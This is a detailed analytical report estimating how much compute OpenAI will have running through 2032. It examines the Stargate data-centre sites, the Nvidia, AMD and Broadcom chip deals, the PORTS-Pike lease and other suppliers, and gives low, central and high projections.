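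Related Digital is developing the Saline Township site, which OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) described as a campus of more than a gigawatt within the 4.5 GW partnership. Verdict reported that construction would start in early 2026 if state regulators approved, but land clearing began in December 2025. The latest image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, from March 2026, shows groundwork for one of three buildings. The local utility, DTE Energy, is due to supply full power in December 2027, but that date can move by a year. Epoch AI assumes a one-year delay and projects 988 MW for the end of 2028.

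The table puts the first public dates next to Epoch AI's latest projections. All capacities are IT capacity.

| Site | Planned size | First stated date | Latest evidence | Projection by quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Whole campus by mid-2026 | 618 MW delivered by 10 September 2026 | 824 MW in Q4 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | First building in second half of 2026 | Full gas-plant permit, 19 November 2026 | 140 MW in Q3 2027, 420 MW in Q4, 700 MW in Q1 2028, 980 MW in Q2, 1,400 MW in Q4 |
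| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | Within about three years of September 2025 | No finished roofs, June 2026 | 1,750 MW in Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | 2028 | Two buildings half roofed, July 2026 | 902 MW in Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | Construction to start in early 2026 | Groundwork for one building, March 2026 | 988 MW in Q4 2028 |

### Is Oracle late?

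Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that some of Oracle's sites for OpenAI had slipped from 2027 to 2028, which Oracle denied. The two accounts may not fully conflict. The New Mexico stormwater permit and the Michigan power agreement both have dates in December 2027, and Epoch AI expects both campuses to be complete a year later. A building finished in December 2027 would still need its chips, so it would start running in 2028 even if nothing went wrong. Oracle could also miss a date reported in the press without missing one in its contract.

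Oracle's denial about Abilene is easier to check. In March 2026 it said that the campus "remains on schedule" and that any claim of a delay to its planned capacity was inaccurate. Six buildings were then due by the middle of the year, but Oracle had delivered only four by 10 September. Oracle might argue that "completion" meant the structures alone, which did look complete in July, but OpenAI can't train a model there until the hardware is installed, so Abilene was late for the purpose of dating compute.

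Oracle's answer about possible delays at its other sites is inconclusive. When an analyst asked in September about New Mexico and Wisconsin, chief executive Clay Magouyrk replied that neither site would affect the company's forecasts for fiscal 2027, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of the call. That fiscal year ends in May 2027, long before anyone expects either campus to open, so a delay would not change the forecasts. Magouyrk also said that construction was going well at both sites, and that large sites open in stages, so a problem at one would not cause a sudden shortfall in a quarter's deliveries. The July images of Wisconsin are consistent with his claim about construction, and Abilene's history supports his claim that large sites open in stages.

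Cleanview also compares Abilene with a campus that Amazon has built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Work on both started around the same time. New Carlisle's capacity was 500 MW in June 2025 and passed 1 GW in March 2026, when it was five times Abilene's. New Carlisle runs on grid power, whereas Crusoe had built its own gas plant at Abilene to move faster. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with a typical $9–11 billion for a building without chips.

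This comparison covers only one competitor, and the gap has since narrowed. Epoch AI now lists New Carlisle at 1,037 MW of IT capacity and Abilene at 824 MW, counting the last two buildings. The comparison is still a reason for caution about Shackelford County and New Mexico, since both depend on much larger private power plants than the one at Abilene.

### Capacity by date

The next table adds up the five sites using Epoch AI's dates.

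| Date | IT capacity | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 618 MW | 0.8 million | Running at Abilene |
| End of June 2027 | 824 MW | 1.0 million | 618 MW confirmed running, 206 MW estimated |
| End of March 2028 | 1,524 MW | 2.6 million | Abilene plus 700 MW projected at Shackelford County |
| End of 2028 | 5,864 MW | 15.3 million | 5,040 MW of it projected, at the four later sites |

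On this schedule, about a quarter of the five sites' IT capacity would be running at the end of March 2028. That quarter would provide only about 17% of the eventual computing power, because the later sites will use newer chips.

The middle two rows could be too low. If Cleanview is right about Shackelford County, the first building would add 140 MW by mid-2027. Even if every building there opened before March 2028, the five-site total for that month would reach only 2,224 MW. The other three campuses might also add a little, since Epoch AI gives only a completion date for each campus and some buildings could open earlier. Epoch AI expects the first Shackelford building to take two years from land clearing. At that pace, the first buildings in New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin would open between October 2027 and January 2028. This seems optimistic, because Baxtel doesn't expect the first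 buildings at Port Washington, the Wisconsin site, until the third quarter of 2028.

The figure for the end of 2028 is more likely to be too high. Epoch AI dates all 3,640 MW in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan to 31 December 2028, so even a short delay would push some of that capacity into 2029. New Mexico accounts for almost half of the 3,640 MW. If the dispute over its gas pipeline delays that site into 2029, the other four sites would have 4,114 MW in total at the end of 2028.

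## When do the Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom systems arrive?

In September and October 2025, OpenAI announced three chip deals. Nvidia was to supply systems with at least 10 GW of capacity, AMD another 6 GW, and Broadcom 10 GW using chips designed by OpenAI. Deliveries under all three deals were supposed to start in the second half of 2026. Many of these chips will go into buildings already included in the site totals, so adding the chip and site figures together would count some capacity twice.

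If a few racks or a first shipment counts as a start, AMD and Broadcom were on time. Delivering a full gigawatt is taking much longer, and none of the deals will be delivered in full for years.

### Nvidia

The September 2025 letter of intent gave a date for only the first of ten gigawatts. OpenAI said that gigawatt would arrive in the second half of 2026 and use Vera Rubin chips.

In August 2026, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* gave a new total of about 12 GW of Nvidia compute through 2030 for OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments". Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, attributes the figure to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reports that OpenAI had committed to all of it. The essay makes a weaker claim, because it includes planned commitments and doesn't give their share of the 12 GW. The total is best treated as announced capacity, of which an unknown part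 is contracted.

According to the essay, the total could grow to about 16 GW if Nvidia extends its support for a campus in Ohio from 4.25 GW to the full 8 GW. The extra 3.75 GW accounts for the whole increase, so the 12 GW must already include the first 4.25 GW in Ohio. That leaves about 7.75 GW for other sites. The five Oracle campuses, with 5,864 MW of planned IT capacity, could hold about three-quarters of that if Oracle fills them all with Nvidia chips.

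The new total has an end date, which the letter lacked, but the essay doesn't mention the first gigawatt promised for 2026 in the letter.

Nvidia delivered Vera CPUs to OpenAI in June 2026, according to *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (郑, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet Yicai. But Vera is the system's general-purpose processor, and the Rubin GPU does most of the AI computation. By late July, complete Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. Google, Microsoft and Oracle are OpenAI compute partners, so OpenAI may have been using some of those racks. Nvidia didn't say which customers were using them, so there isn't enough evidence to count any Vera Rubin capacity as running for OpenAI.

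A full gigawatt by the end of 2026 looks out of reach. Shackelford County will probably be the first Oracle site with Vera Rubin, and on Epoch AI's schedule it would reach about 1 GW of total site power in March 2028, with its fifth building. If the gigawatt in the letter refers to IT capacity, Shackelford would pass it in the second half of 2028. OpenAI could get there sooner by combining Shackelford with racks at Microsoft or other cloud companies, but none of them has published a schedule showing this.

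### PORTS-Pike

The Ohio campus, called PORTS-Pike, is larger than the five Oracle sites combined. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 GW of IT capacity there, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centre, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to be available in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032. It says it needs the capacity to train its most advanced models and serve customers.

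Some press reports describe the campus as a 10 GW project, including *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Both figures are correct, because SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 GW of new power generation to support 8 GW of IT capacity (NVIDIA, 2026).

The 8 GW is contracted under the lease, but OpenAI starts paying only when SB Energy has completed capacity ready to lease. OpenAI also says that development depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI could therefore get much less than 8 GW, or get it late.

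The first 800 MW is the easiest part because it can run largely on the existing network of AEP, the local utility. The rest needs new gas plants and a high-voltage line about 50 miles long. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, published after the August announcement, reports that the long-term plan includes 9.2 GW of gas generation, but that the plant now moving toward a permit, the PORTS Energy Center, would provide only about 2 GW. Its developer wants to start building in the first quarter of 2027 and bring the first units into commercial operation in the third quarter of 2028.

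Two gigawatts of generation would support about 1.6 GW of IT capacity at the campus's ratio of ten to eight. Adding the first 800 MW brings the total to 2.4 GW, a little over half of the initial 4.25 GW. The rest would need more power plants, and the developers have published no comparable schedule for those.

Both the gas plant and the transmission line need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that decides where such projects can go. The federal government has put the campus in a programme that coordinates environmental reviews, and key parts of the current review are scheduled to finish in late December 2026. In July, Ohio's environmental regulator found a water-quality application for the project incomplete and asked for more information, including on wetlands and endangered species. The regulator did not refuse the application, but a few such requests could use up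 any slack in the 2028 date.

Nvidia does more to finance OpenAI's data centers than to build them. Under the 2025 letter, it intended to invest in OpenAI as each gigawatt started up. At PORTS-Pike, it is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing part of the value of OpenAI's lease. If OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or misses required lease payments, Nvidia generally has to cover the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever the owners recover from a new tenant or a sale. Data Center Frontier reports that these payments are capped at $105 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays.

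The guarantee should make the early buildings easier to finance, because lenders no longer have to rely only on OpenAI's ability to pay rent for 20 years. It won't speed up gas turbine deliveries or permits. It also covers only the initial 4.25 GW, less than Nvidia had originally discussed, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. Nvidia has an option to support the other 3.75 GW.

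| Part of PORTS-Pike | IT capacity | Expected dates | Still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 800 MW, contracted | 2028 | Permits, financing and construction |
| Rest of the part with Nvidia's guarantee | 3,450 MW, contracted | 2028 to 2030 | New gas plants and a transmission line as well |
| Remainder | about 3,750 MW, contracted | By 2032 | The same, plus credit support from Nvidia or someone else |

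The table assumes that the first 800 MW is IT capacity, which OpenAI doesn't specify, and that it falls within Nvidia's initial 4.25 GW. The middle row's dates come from Nvidia, which expects its guarantee to take effect in stages as data centres open between 2028 and 2030.

The dates in the last row don't fit well with Nvidia's larger total. To reach 16 GW of Nvidia compute "through 2030", OpenAI would need all 8 GW at PORTS-Pike by then, but it expects construction to end two years later. Nvidia may be counting orders that OpenAI places by 2030, including some for machines that start later. The 12 GW figure doesn't have this problem because it includes only the initial 4.25 GW.

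Nvidia's essay suggests that the campus's 1.5 million GPUs per generation of hardware refer to the initial 4.25 GW, not all 8 GW. It values each hardware generation at $150–200 billion, which is $35–47 billion per gigawatt for 4.25 GW or $19–25 billion for 8 GW. Nvidia values the wider 16 GW opportunity at roughly $600 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt, which fits only the 4.25 GW reading. The campus would therefore hold about 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt of IT capacity, or 282,000 per gigawatt of power generation. The second number is close to Foxconn's 256,000 for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, so the earlier estimate of chips per gigawatt looks about right.

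### AMD

In October 2025 AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of its Instinct GPUs over several years, starting with 1 GW of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026. The companies presented this as a signed agreement, which made it firmer than Nvidia's letter, but they set no date for completing the full 6 GW.

AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant (a right to buy shares) for up to 160 million AMD shares. According to Observer, the warrant depends on purchases, AMD's share price and other conditions. Under the terms the companies announced, the first part vests, or becomes usable, when OpenAI deploys the first gigawatt, and later parts vest as its purchases grow toward 6 GW. The warrant gives OpenAI an incentive to keep buying, which suggests that it had not placed firm orders for all 6 GW at the start.

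The first systems arrived on time. On 3 November 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had begun shipping the MI455X, a chip in that series, in volume during the third quarter. She named five customers, including OpenAI, that had brought their first Helios racks online. (Helios is AMD's rack-sized system, comparable to the Nvidia racks at Abilene.) Su said customers were running their latest models on these racks, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. So OpenAI has some AMD capacity running, but Su didn't say how much.

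Judging by AMD's revenue, the amount is probably small. Its data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter, including sales from a large and fast-growing business in ordinary server processors. At Nvidia's prices for PORTS-Pike, a gigawatt of systems would cost at least $35 billion. Even at half that price, a gigawatt would have cost about twice AMD's data-centre revenue for the quarter, and OpenAI was sharing the early supply with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Su expected Helios deliveries to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, but OpenAI would have a gigawatt by the end of December only if the increase were enormous.

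The first gigawatt is therefore almost certainly late, so the first part of the warrant probably hasn't vested, although AMD's November statements don't settle this directly. Vesting would be useful evidence of deployment. A company can describe a handful of racks as a successful deployment, but it has a strong reason to count gigawatts carefully when the count decides whether a customer receives shares.

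The best-documented part of the remaining capacity is OpenAI's 457 MW contract with TensorWave, which should start delivering in the first half of 2027 and finish by early 2028. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, confirms that the contract falls under the AMD partnership. TensorWave is the first specialised AI cloud company the partners have named as a supplier in that partnership. It will reserve the capacity exclusively for OpenAI at several undisclosed US sites.

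TensorWave's whole contract is less than half a gigawatt, so OpenAI needs at least 543 MW from other providers to complete the first gigawatt. Oracle and Microsoft might supply it, since both already have Helios racks. On AMD's November call, an analyst referred to roughly 3 GW of AMD deployments planned for 2027 across all customers. If OpenAI received a third of that, it would pass a gigawatt around the end of 2027. The one-third share is a guess, but that date is close to TensorWave's completion date, so late 2027 or early 2028 seems a reasonable estimate for the first gigawatt.

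The analyst had asked whether customers would have enough money and land to install those 3 GW. Su replied that AMD had planned the expansion with them and knew which data centres the GPUs were going to, which is some reassurance about 2027. She gave no such details about the other 5 GW in OpenAI's agreement, which still have no delivery date.

### Broadcom

The Broadcom plan is unusual because the companies announced it before the chip existed. OpenAI designs the chip, while Broadcom prepares the design for manufacturing and supplies the networking that connects the chips. In October 2025 the companies announced a plan to deploy 10 GW of these systems, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. Their announcement described the part covering the racks as a term sheet, which normally sets out the main terms before a full contract, although Tom's Hardware called the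 plan a signed multi-year deal.

The first chip is called Jalapeño. When OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June, engineering samples were running AI models in the lab. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said on a 2 September earnings call that the company had shipped Jalapeño in its third fiscal quarter, which ended on 2 August. Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* has the English transcript with a Chinese translation.

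These shipments did not mean that OpenAI had new capacity to use. On 25 August, more than three weeks after Broadcom's quarter ended, OpenAI was still working on the chip's software and checking that the chip was ready for production. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the company planned to begin deploying the chip in its data centres by the end of the year. If it does, deployment will begin within the promised half-year, though probably with only a small part of the first gigawatt.

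On the September call, Tan said Jalapeño was on track for a planned deployment of 1.3 GW in 2027. He also said he had "line of sight" to OpenAI deploying more than 5 GW of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. The first gigawatt should therefore arrive during 2027, about a year after the first shipments, and most of the 10 GW should follow in 2028 and 2029.

It isn't completely clear whether the 5 GW is the amount for 2028 alone or the total by the end of that year. Tan said that with this amount OpenAI would be Broadcom's second-largest customer for custom chips in 2028, which suggests an annual figure. If so, OpenAI would have about 6.3 GW by the end of 2028 and would need 3.7 GW more in 2029. If he meant a running total, it would need about 5 GW in 2029. Broadcom could meet the original end date either way, but in the second case only if it didn't slow down.

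| Broadcom systems for OpenAI | Added in the year | Total, if the 2028 figure is annual | Total, if the 2028 figure is cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | First deployment, size not stated | Small | Small |
| 2027, projected | 1.3 GW | About 1.3 GW | About 1.3 GW |
| 2028, projected | Over 5 GW or about 3.7 GW | Over 6.3 GW | Over 5 GW |
| 2029, needed to finish on time | About 3.7 GW or about 5 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |

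"Line of sight" is also weaker than a signed order. The 2028 volume depends partly on the second-generation chip, which in September was still approaching tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI and Broadcom took Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which suggests they can work quickly. But Jalapeño's deployment hasn't yet shown whether they can install several gigawatts in a year.

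Tan said that Broadcom had secured enough supply to meet its total AI revenue forecasts for 2027 and 2028. OpenAI still needs data-centre space for the chips and a way to pay for them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Tan's forecast accounts for how many data-centre sites will be available. Broadcom has set up a financing arrangement with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, intended to support more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion went to a 1 GW deployment for Anthropic. Broadcom's finance chief did not announce any completed financing for OpenAI's share on the September call.

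OpenAI may not get all of the chips for its own work, because The Decoder reports that Microsoft was expected to buy 40% of them. If that share applied to the 1.3 GW in 2027 and Microsoft kept its chips for its own customers, OpenAI would have only about 0.8 GW. Microsoft could instead rent its chips to OpenAI, since the June announcement names Microsoft as a data-centre partner for the programme.

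OpenAI designed Jalapeño for inference, not training, so the chip would help train a model mainly by freeing Nvidia or AMD machines from serving customers. OpenAI says it will keep using chips from Nvidia and other partners for both training and inference.

A gigawatt of Jalapeño could free more than a gigawatt of older machines. In OpenAI's own tests on three publicly available models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as comparable Blackwell systems. The tests compared the chips' rated power and left out the rest of the data centre. Blackwell will also be old by the time Jalapeño reaches a gigawatt in 2027. According to Yicai's July report, Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin produces ten times as much output per megawatt as its earlier Blackwell racks on one of the same three models. The two companies used different test conditions, so the figures don't show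 which new chip is better, but Jalapeño's advantage over Blackwell is weak evidence of how it will compare with Vera Rubin.

### Promised and expected dates

The suppliers' plans may not all be compatible. If Nvidia reaches 12 GW and AMD and Broadcom deliver in full, OpenAI will need space and money for 28 GW of new and existing systems. The AMD and Broadcom systems can't go to PORTS-Pike, because the campus will host only Nvidia hardware.

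Altman raised a similar concern in November, according to Fakti. He warned that several chipmakers were planning around the same purchases by OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other customers, even though data centres can open only so fast. Fakti is not a careful source (the same article gives CoreWeave a quarterly loss of $709 billion), but the concern is reasonable. A delay in one supplier's deliveries would not necessarily reduce OpenAI's total if another supplier took the space. For the same reason, the full volumes in the table are less certain than the first gigawatts.

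| Deal and stage | Promised in 2025 | Latest evidence or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, first Vera Rubin systems | Second half of 2026 | CPUs delivered in June 2026; no confirmed racks running for OpenAI |
| Nvidia, first gigawatt | Second half of 2026 | Projected for 2028 at Shackelford County alone; possibly sooner with other sites |
| Nvidia, full volume | At least 10 GW announced, no end date | About 12 GW through 2030, partly existing and partly planned |
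| AMD, first racks | Second half of 2026 | Running by 3 November 2026 |
| AMD, first gigawatt | Second half of 2026 | Estimated for late 2027 or early 2028 |
| AMD, full volume | 6 GW under a signed agreement, no end date | Still no end date |
| Broadcom, first chips | Second half of 2026 | Shipped by 2 August 2026; deployment planned by the end of the year |
| Broadcom, first gigawatt | No separate date | Projected for 2027 |
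| Broadcom, full volume | 10 GW announced for the end of 2029 | Still possible by the end of 2029, with most of it after 2027 |

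## How much compute will OpenAI have running in each year to 2032?

The chip and site schedules leave out most of the machines OpenAI already uses. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of compute at the end of 2025, and only 206 MW of that was at Abilene. Cloud companies supplied nearly all the rest. An estimate for later years therefore has to start from the 1.9 GW and add the capacity of each new building once.

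### From 0.2 GW to 1.9 GW

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026) put the company's compute at 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, roughly tripling each year. She argued that OpenAI's revenue had grown at the same rate because compute limited how many customers it could serve. That argument only works if the figures count machines in use, so they describe running capacity.

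Friar didn't say whether her gigawatt figures measure IT capacity or total site power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats them as IT capacity at the end of each year, partly because this fits better with what OpenAI reportedly spent. If they measure total site power, OpenAI's compute would be up to 30% lower. The figures also seem to leave out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own Azure customers. Epoch AI thinks these might add about 25%, or 50% at most. The estimate below also leaves them out, because OpenAI doesn't control them.

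OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than its capacity in gigawatts because the chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is about 17 times the figure two years earlier. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, so research uses only part of the capacity in this series.

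OpenAI does not appear to have published a matching figure for 2026. In an April 2026 memo to investors, it forecast a "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to reach this within a year, while Epoch AI dates the forecast to 2027, which could mean as late as December of that year. Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of 2027 as an illustration and cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for the end of 2026.

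OpenAI's spending gives a rough check on those forecasts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from a reported $16 billion in 2025. If capacity rose steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during 2025, it averaged 1.25 GW and cost about $12.8 billion per gigawatt. The Oracle contract implies a similar price, about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year. At those prices, $50 billion would pay for an average of 3.8 to 3.9 GW during 2026. If capacity again rose steadily, it would reach 5.6 to 5.9 GW by December.

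This agrees well with the outside forecasts, although the forecasters may have worked from the same spending figure. Some of the money could also be going to deposits or to machines that start later. The construction visible to outsiders suggests a lower number. Abilene added about 0.4 GW between January and September. According to SemiAnalysis, CoreWeave was on track for 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but that covers all its customers and is only about 0.85 GW more than a year earlier. To reach 5.5 GW, OpenAI would have needed around 3 GW of new capacity from its cloud suppliers in one year, on top of Abilene.

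FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have* (2026) projects far less, about 2.2 GW at the end of 2027. OpenAI's 2025 machines and the rest of Abilene already come to about 2.5 GW, so FutureSearch probably left out most of the capacity that OpenAI rents from cloud companies.

### The 10 GW and 30 GW totals

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had surpassed the goal it set in January 2025 of "securing 10GW of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029", and that it had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The 10 GW was capacity that OpenAI had signed contracts for, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). In the same week, Oracle described only 200 MW of Abilene as operational.

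OpenAI didn't list the contracts, but the known ones nearly reach the total:

- 4.5 GW from the Oracle agreement
- 1.2 GW at Abilene
- 2 GW from Amazon
- 1 GW at a campus in Milam County, Texas
- 0.75 GW from the chipmaker Cerebras

These add up to 9.45 GW, and contracts with Microsoft or CoreWeave could easily supply the rest. OpenAI may have counted differently, since the list mixes IT capacity with total site power.

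The 30 GW goal is further from being built. In the April memo, OpenAI said it had identified over 8 GW and was "planning 30GW by 2030", according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Kim's source said the company had "line of sight" to another 14 GW. Even if all of that arrives, the total is about 22 GW, which leaves about 8 GW with no identified source. Six months earlier, Altman had called about 30 GW "committed", but the memo's word "planning" is more accurate.

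*OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (Carroll, 2026) reports that an OpenAI graphic from the same month shows the "8+ GW" beside the 10 GW commitment. About three weeks after the memo, OpenAI said it had passed 10 GW. "Identified" and "secured" may cover different things, so the two figures don't establish that OpenAI signed 2 GW of contracts in those three weeks.

OpenAI has since made two large additions, the 8 GW lease at PORTS-Pike and a Georgia project with a 3.2 GW power supply. These bring its secured capacity to roughly 20 GW, but neither project is due to deliver anything before 2028.

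### Why the announcements can't be added

Nvidia's announcements show that adding up announced capacity can easily give the wrong total. TrendForce describes the September 2025 letter as a plan for 10 GW. In February 2026 OpenAI secured 5 GW of Nvidia capacity, according to a headline in the trade publication Converge Digest. In August Nvidia put its total at about 12 GW through 2030.

Nvidia's August total of 12 GW covers OpenAI's existing and planned commitments, so it should already include whatever survives of the first two deals. Adding up the headline figures gives 27 GW, which would count those deals twice. Adding the buildings as well, with 5.9 GW of planned IT capacity at the five Oracle campuses and 4.25 GW at the first part of PORTS-Pike, brings the sum to about 37 GW and makes the error worse. If Oracle fills its campuses with Nvidia chips, the 12 GW also includes the machines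 for all those buildings. The true figure is then 12 GW, less than a third of the sum, and some of it is only planned.

TensorWave's 457 MW for OpenAI is a smaller example of the same overlap, because it is part of AMD's 6 GW. Dina reports that TensorWave has also secured more than 2 GW of data-centre capacity, which presumably includes the space for the 457 MW, so one set of machines can appear in three companies' totals.

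Georgia's 3.2 GW and the 10 GW that Deutscher reported for PORTS-Pike are figures for electricity supply, not IT capacity. At the 1.4 ratio of total power to IT capacity used for Abilene, Georgia's supply would support about 2.3 GW of computers.

Some of the capacity also depends on options, such as Nvidia's at PORTS-Pike, or on OpenAI continuing to buy, as with AMD's 6 GW. Friar wrote that OpenAI structures its contracts "with flexibility across providers and hardware types" and commits capital in tranches as demand appears. This protects OpenAI if growth slows, but it means a signed total can shrink or move to another supplier.

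The simplest way to avoid all this is to count buildings and ignore the chip deals, because every chip needs a building and a late chip delivery matters only if it leaves a building empty.

### The other suppliers

*The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists OpenAI's partners as of August. Besides Oracle, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, they include Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, CoreWeave, Cerebras, SB Energy and SoftBank. Google isn't on the list, although OpenAI signed a cloud deal with it in 2025.

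Microsoft is probably the most important supplier in the near term. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The amount was stated only in dollars, but at the Oracle contract's price it would pay for 3.2 GW for almost six years. Microsoft has signed binding contracts for 10 GW of data centres so far in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, but it also has its own products and other customers to serve, so the 10 GW can't be counted as OpenAI's.

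Amazon's 2 GW was most of the capacity that OpenAI added in the 90 days before its April announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It is to run on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. OpenAI will have to share the Trainium supply with Anthropic, for which Amazon was aiming to bring 1 GW online in 2026. Cerebras, which makes very large chips for fast inference, signed a contract in January 2026 to supply OpenAI with 750 MW in stages through 2028.

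OpenAI hoped the Milam County campus would be the first data centre it built itself, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, they agreed in January 2026 that SB Energy would build and operate the 1 GW campus and OpenAI would control the design. If work started that January and went at Abilene's pace, the first building would open around May 2027 and the whole campus in mid-2028.

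The Georgia site, Project Camellia, comes later. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that Georgia Power will deliver the site's 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032. The utility can cut the supply by up to 1 GW when demand on the grid is high, so nearly a third of the campus may have to slow down or stop at those times. The site will cost $30 billion (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*), or about $9.4 billion per gigawatt. That is a typical price for buildings without chips, so the machines will probably cost extra.

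Outside the United States, the largest project is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025 as a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. They expected the first 200 MW in 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused its UK project because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. The estimate includes no compute from either project.

### The estimate

The central case adds up the capacity of four groups of buildings. All figures are estimates of running IT capacity in gigawatts, and dates after September 2026 are projections.

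| Central case, GW | Sept 2026 | Mid-2027 | March 2028 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity outside Abilene at the end of 2025 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Five Oracle campuses | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| New capacity from cloud companies | 0.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Milam County, UAE, Georgia and PORTS-Pike | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
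| **Total** | **3.1** | **4.9** | **7.4** | **12.2** | **19.4** | **22.6** |

The first row assumes that OpenAI keeps the space and power it had in 2025, even if it replaces the chips.

The second follows Epoch AI's dates for Oracle's sites, except that it moves New Mexico's 1.75 GW into 2029. SemiAnalysis reports that an Oracle site developed by STACK Infrastructure has slipped to 2029 because it has no gas pipeline. STACK is one of the developers in Doña Ana County, where the state has blocked a pipeline, so the delayed site is almost certainly the New Mexico campus.

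New cloud capacity is the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI would have had 2.3 GW running in September 2026 without any of it, and about 4 GW if it was on a path to 5.5 GW by December. The central case is roughly midway between the two, with 0.8 GW of new cloud capacity, and adds about 1.4 GW every nine months until new cloud capacity reaches 6.4 GW. Half of this comes from contracts with a stated size: Amazon's 2 GW, Cerebras' 750 MW and TensorWave's 457 MW. The other half is an allowance for Microsoft, CoreWeave and Google, and the $250 billion Microsoft contract is large enough to pay for it. If part of that contract renews the rental of machines OpenAI already uses, the allowance is too high.

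For the last row, the central case assumes:

- Milam County has 0.4 GW running in early 2028 and 1 GW at the end of that year.
- Stargate UAE has 0.2 GW by mid-2027, 0.4 GW at the end of 2028 and 1 GW by 2030.
- Georgia reaches 1 GW of IT capacity in 2030 and 2.3 GW in 2032.
- PORTS-Pike misses 2028 because of its outstanding permits. It then reaches 2.4 GW in 2030, the amount its existing grid connection and first gas plant could support, and about 4.3 GW in 2032.

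The low case treats Friar's 1.9 GW as total site power, which reduces the first row to 1.2 GW. It halves the last two rows at every date. It also moves Wisconsin and Michigan from the last day of 2028 into 2029, and New Mexico to some time after 2030.

The high case assumes OpenAI meets its own targets, and uses those instead of the buildings. It starts at 5.5 GW at the end of 2026, the middle of the outside forecasts, and rises to 12 GW at the end of 2027. It then grows by the same percentage each year to reach 30 GW at the end of 2030. OpenAI has no comparable target for 2032, so after 2030 this case adds 6 GW a year, the average yearly increase for 2028 to 2030.

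| Estimated running IT capacity, GW | Low | Central | High | Central, six months late | Central, twelve months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Mid-2027 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| End of March 2028 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 13.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
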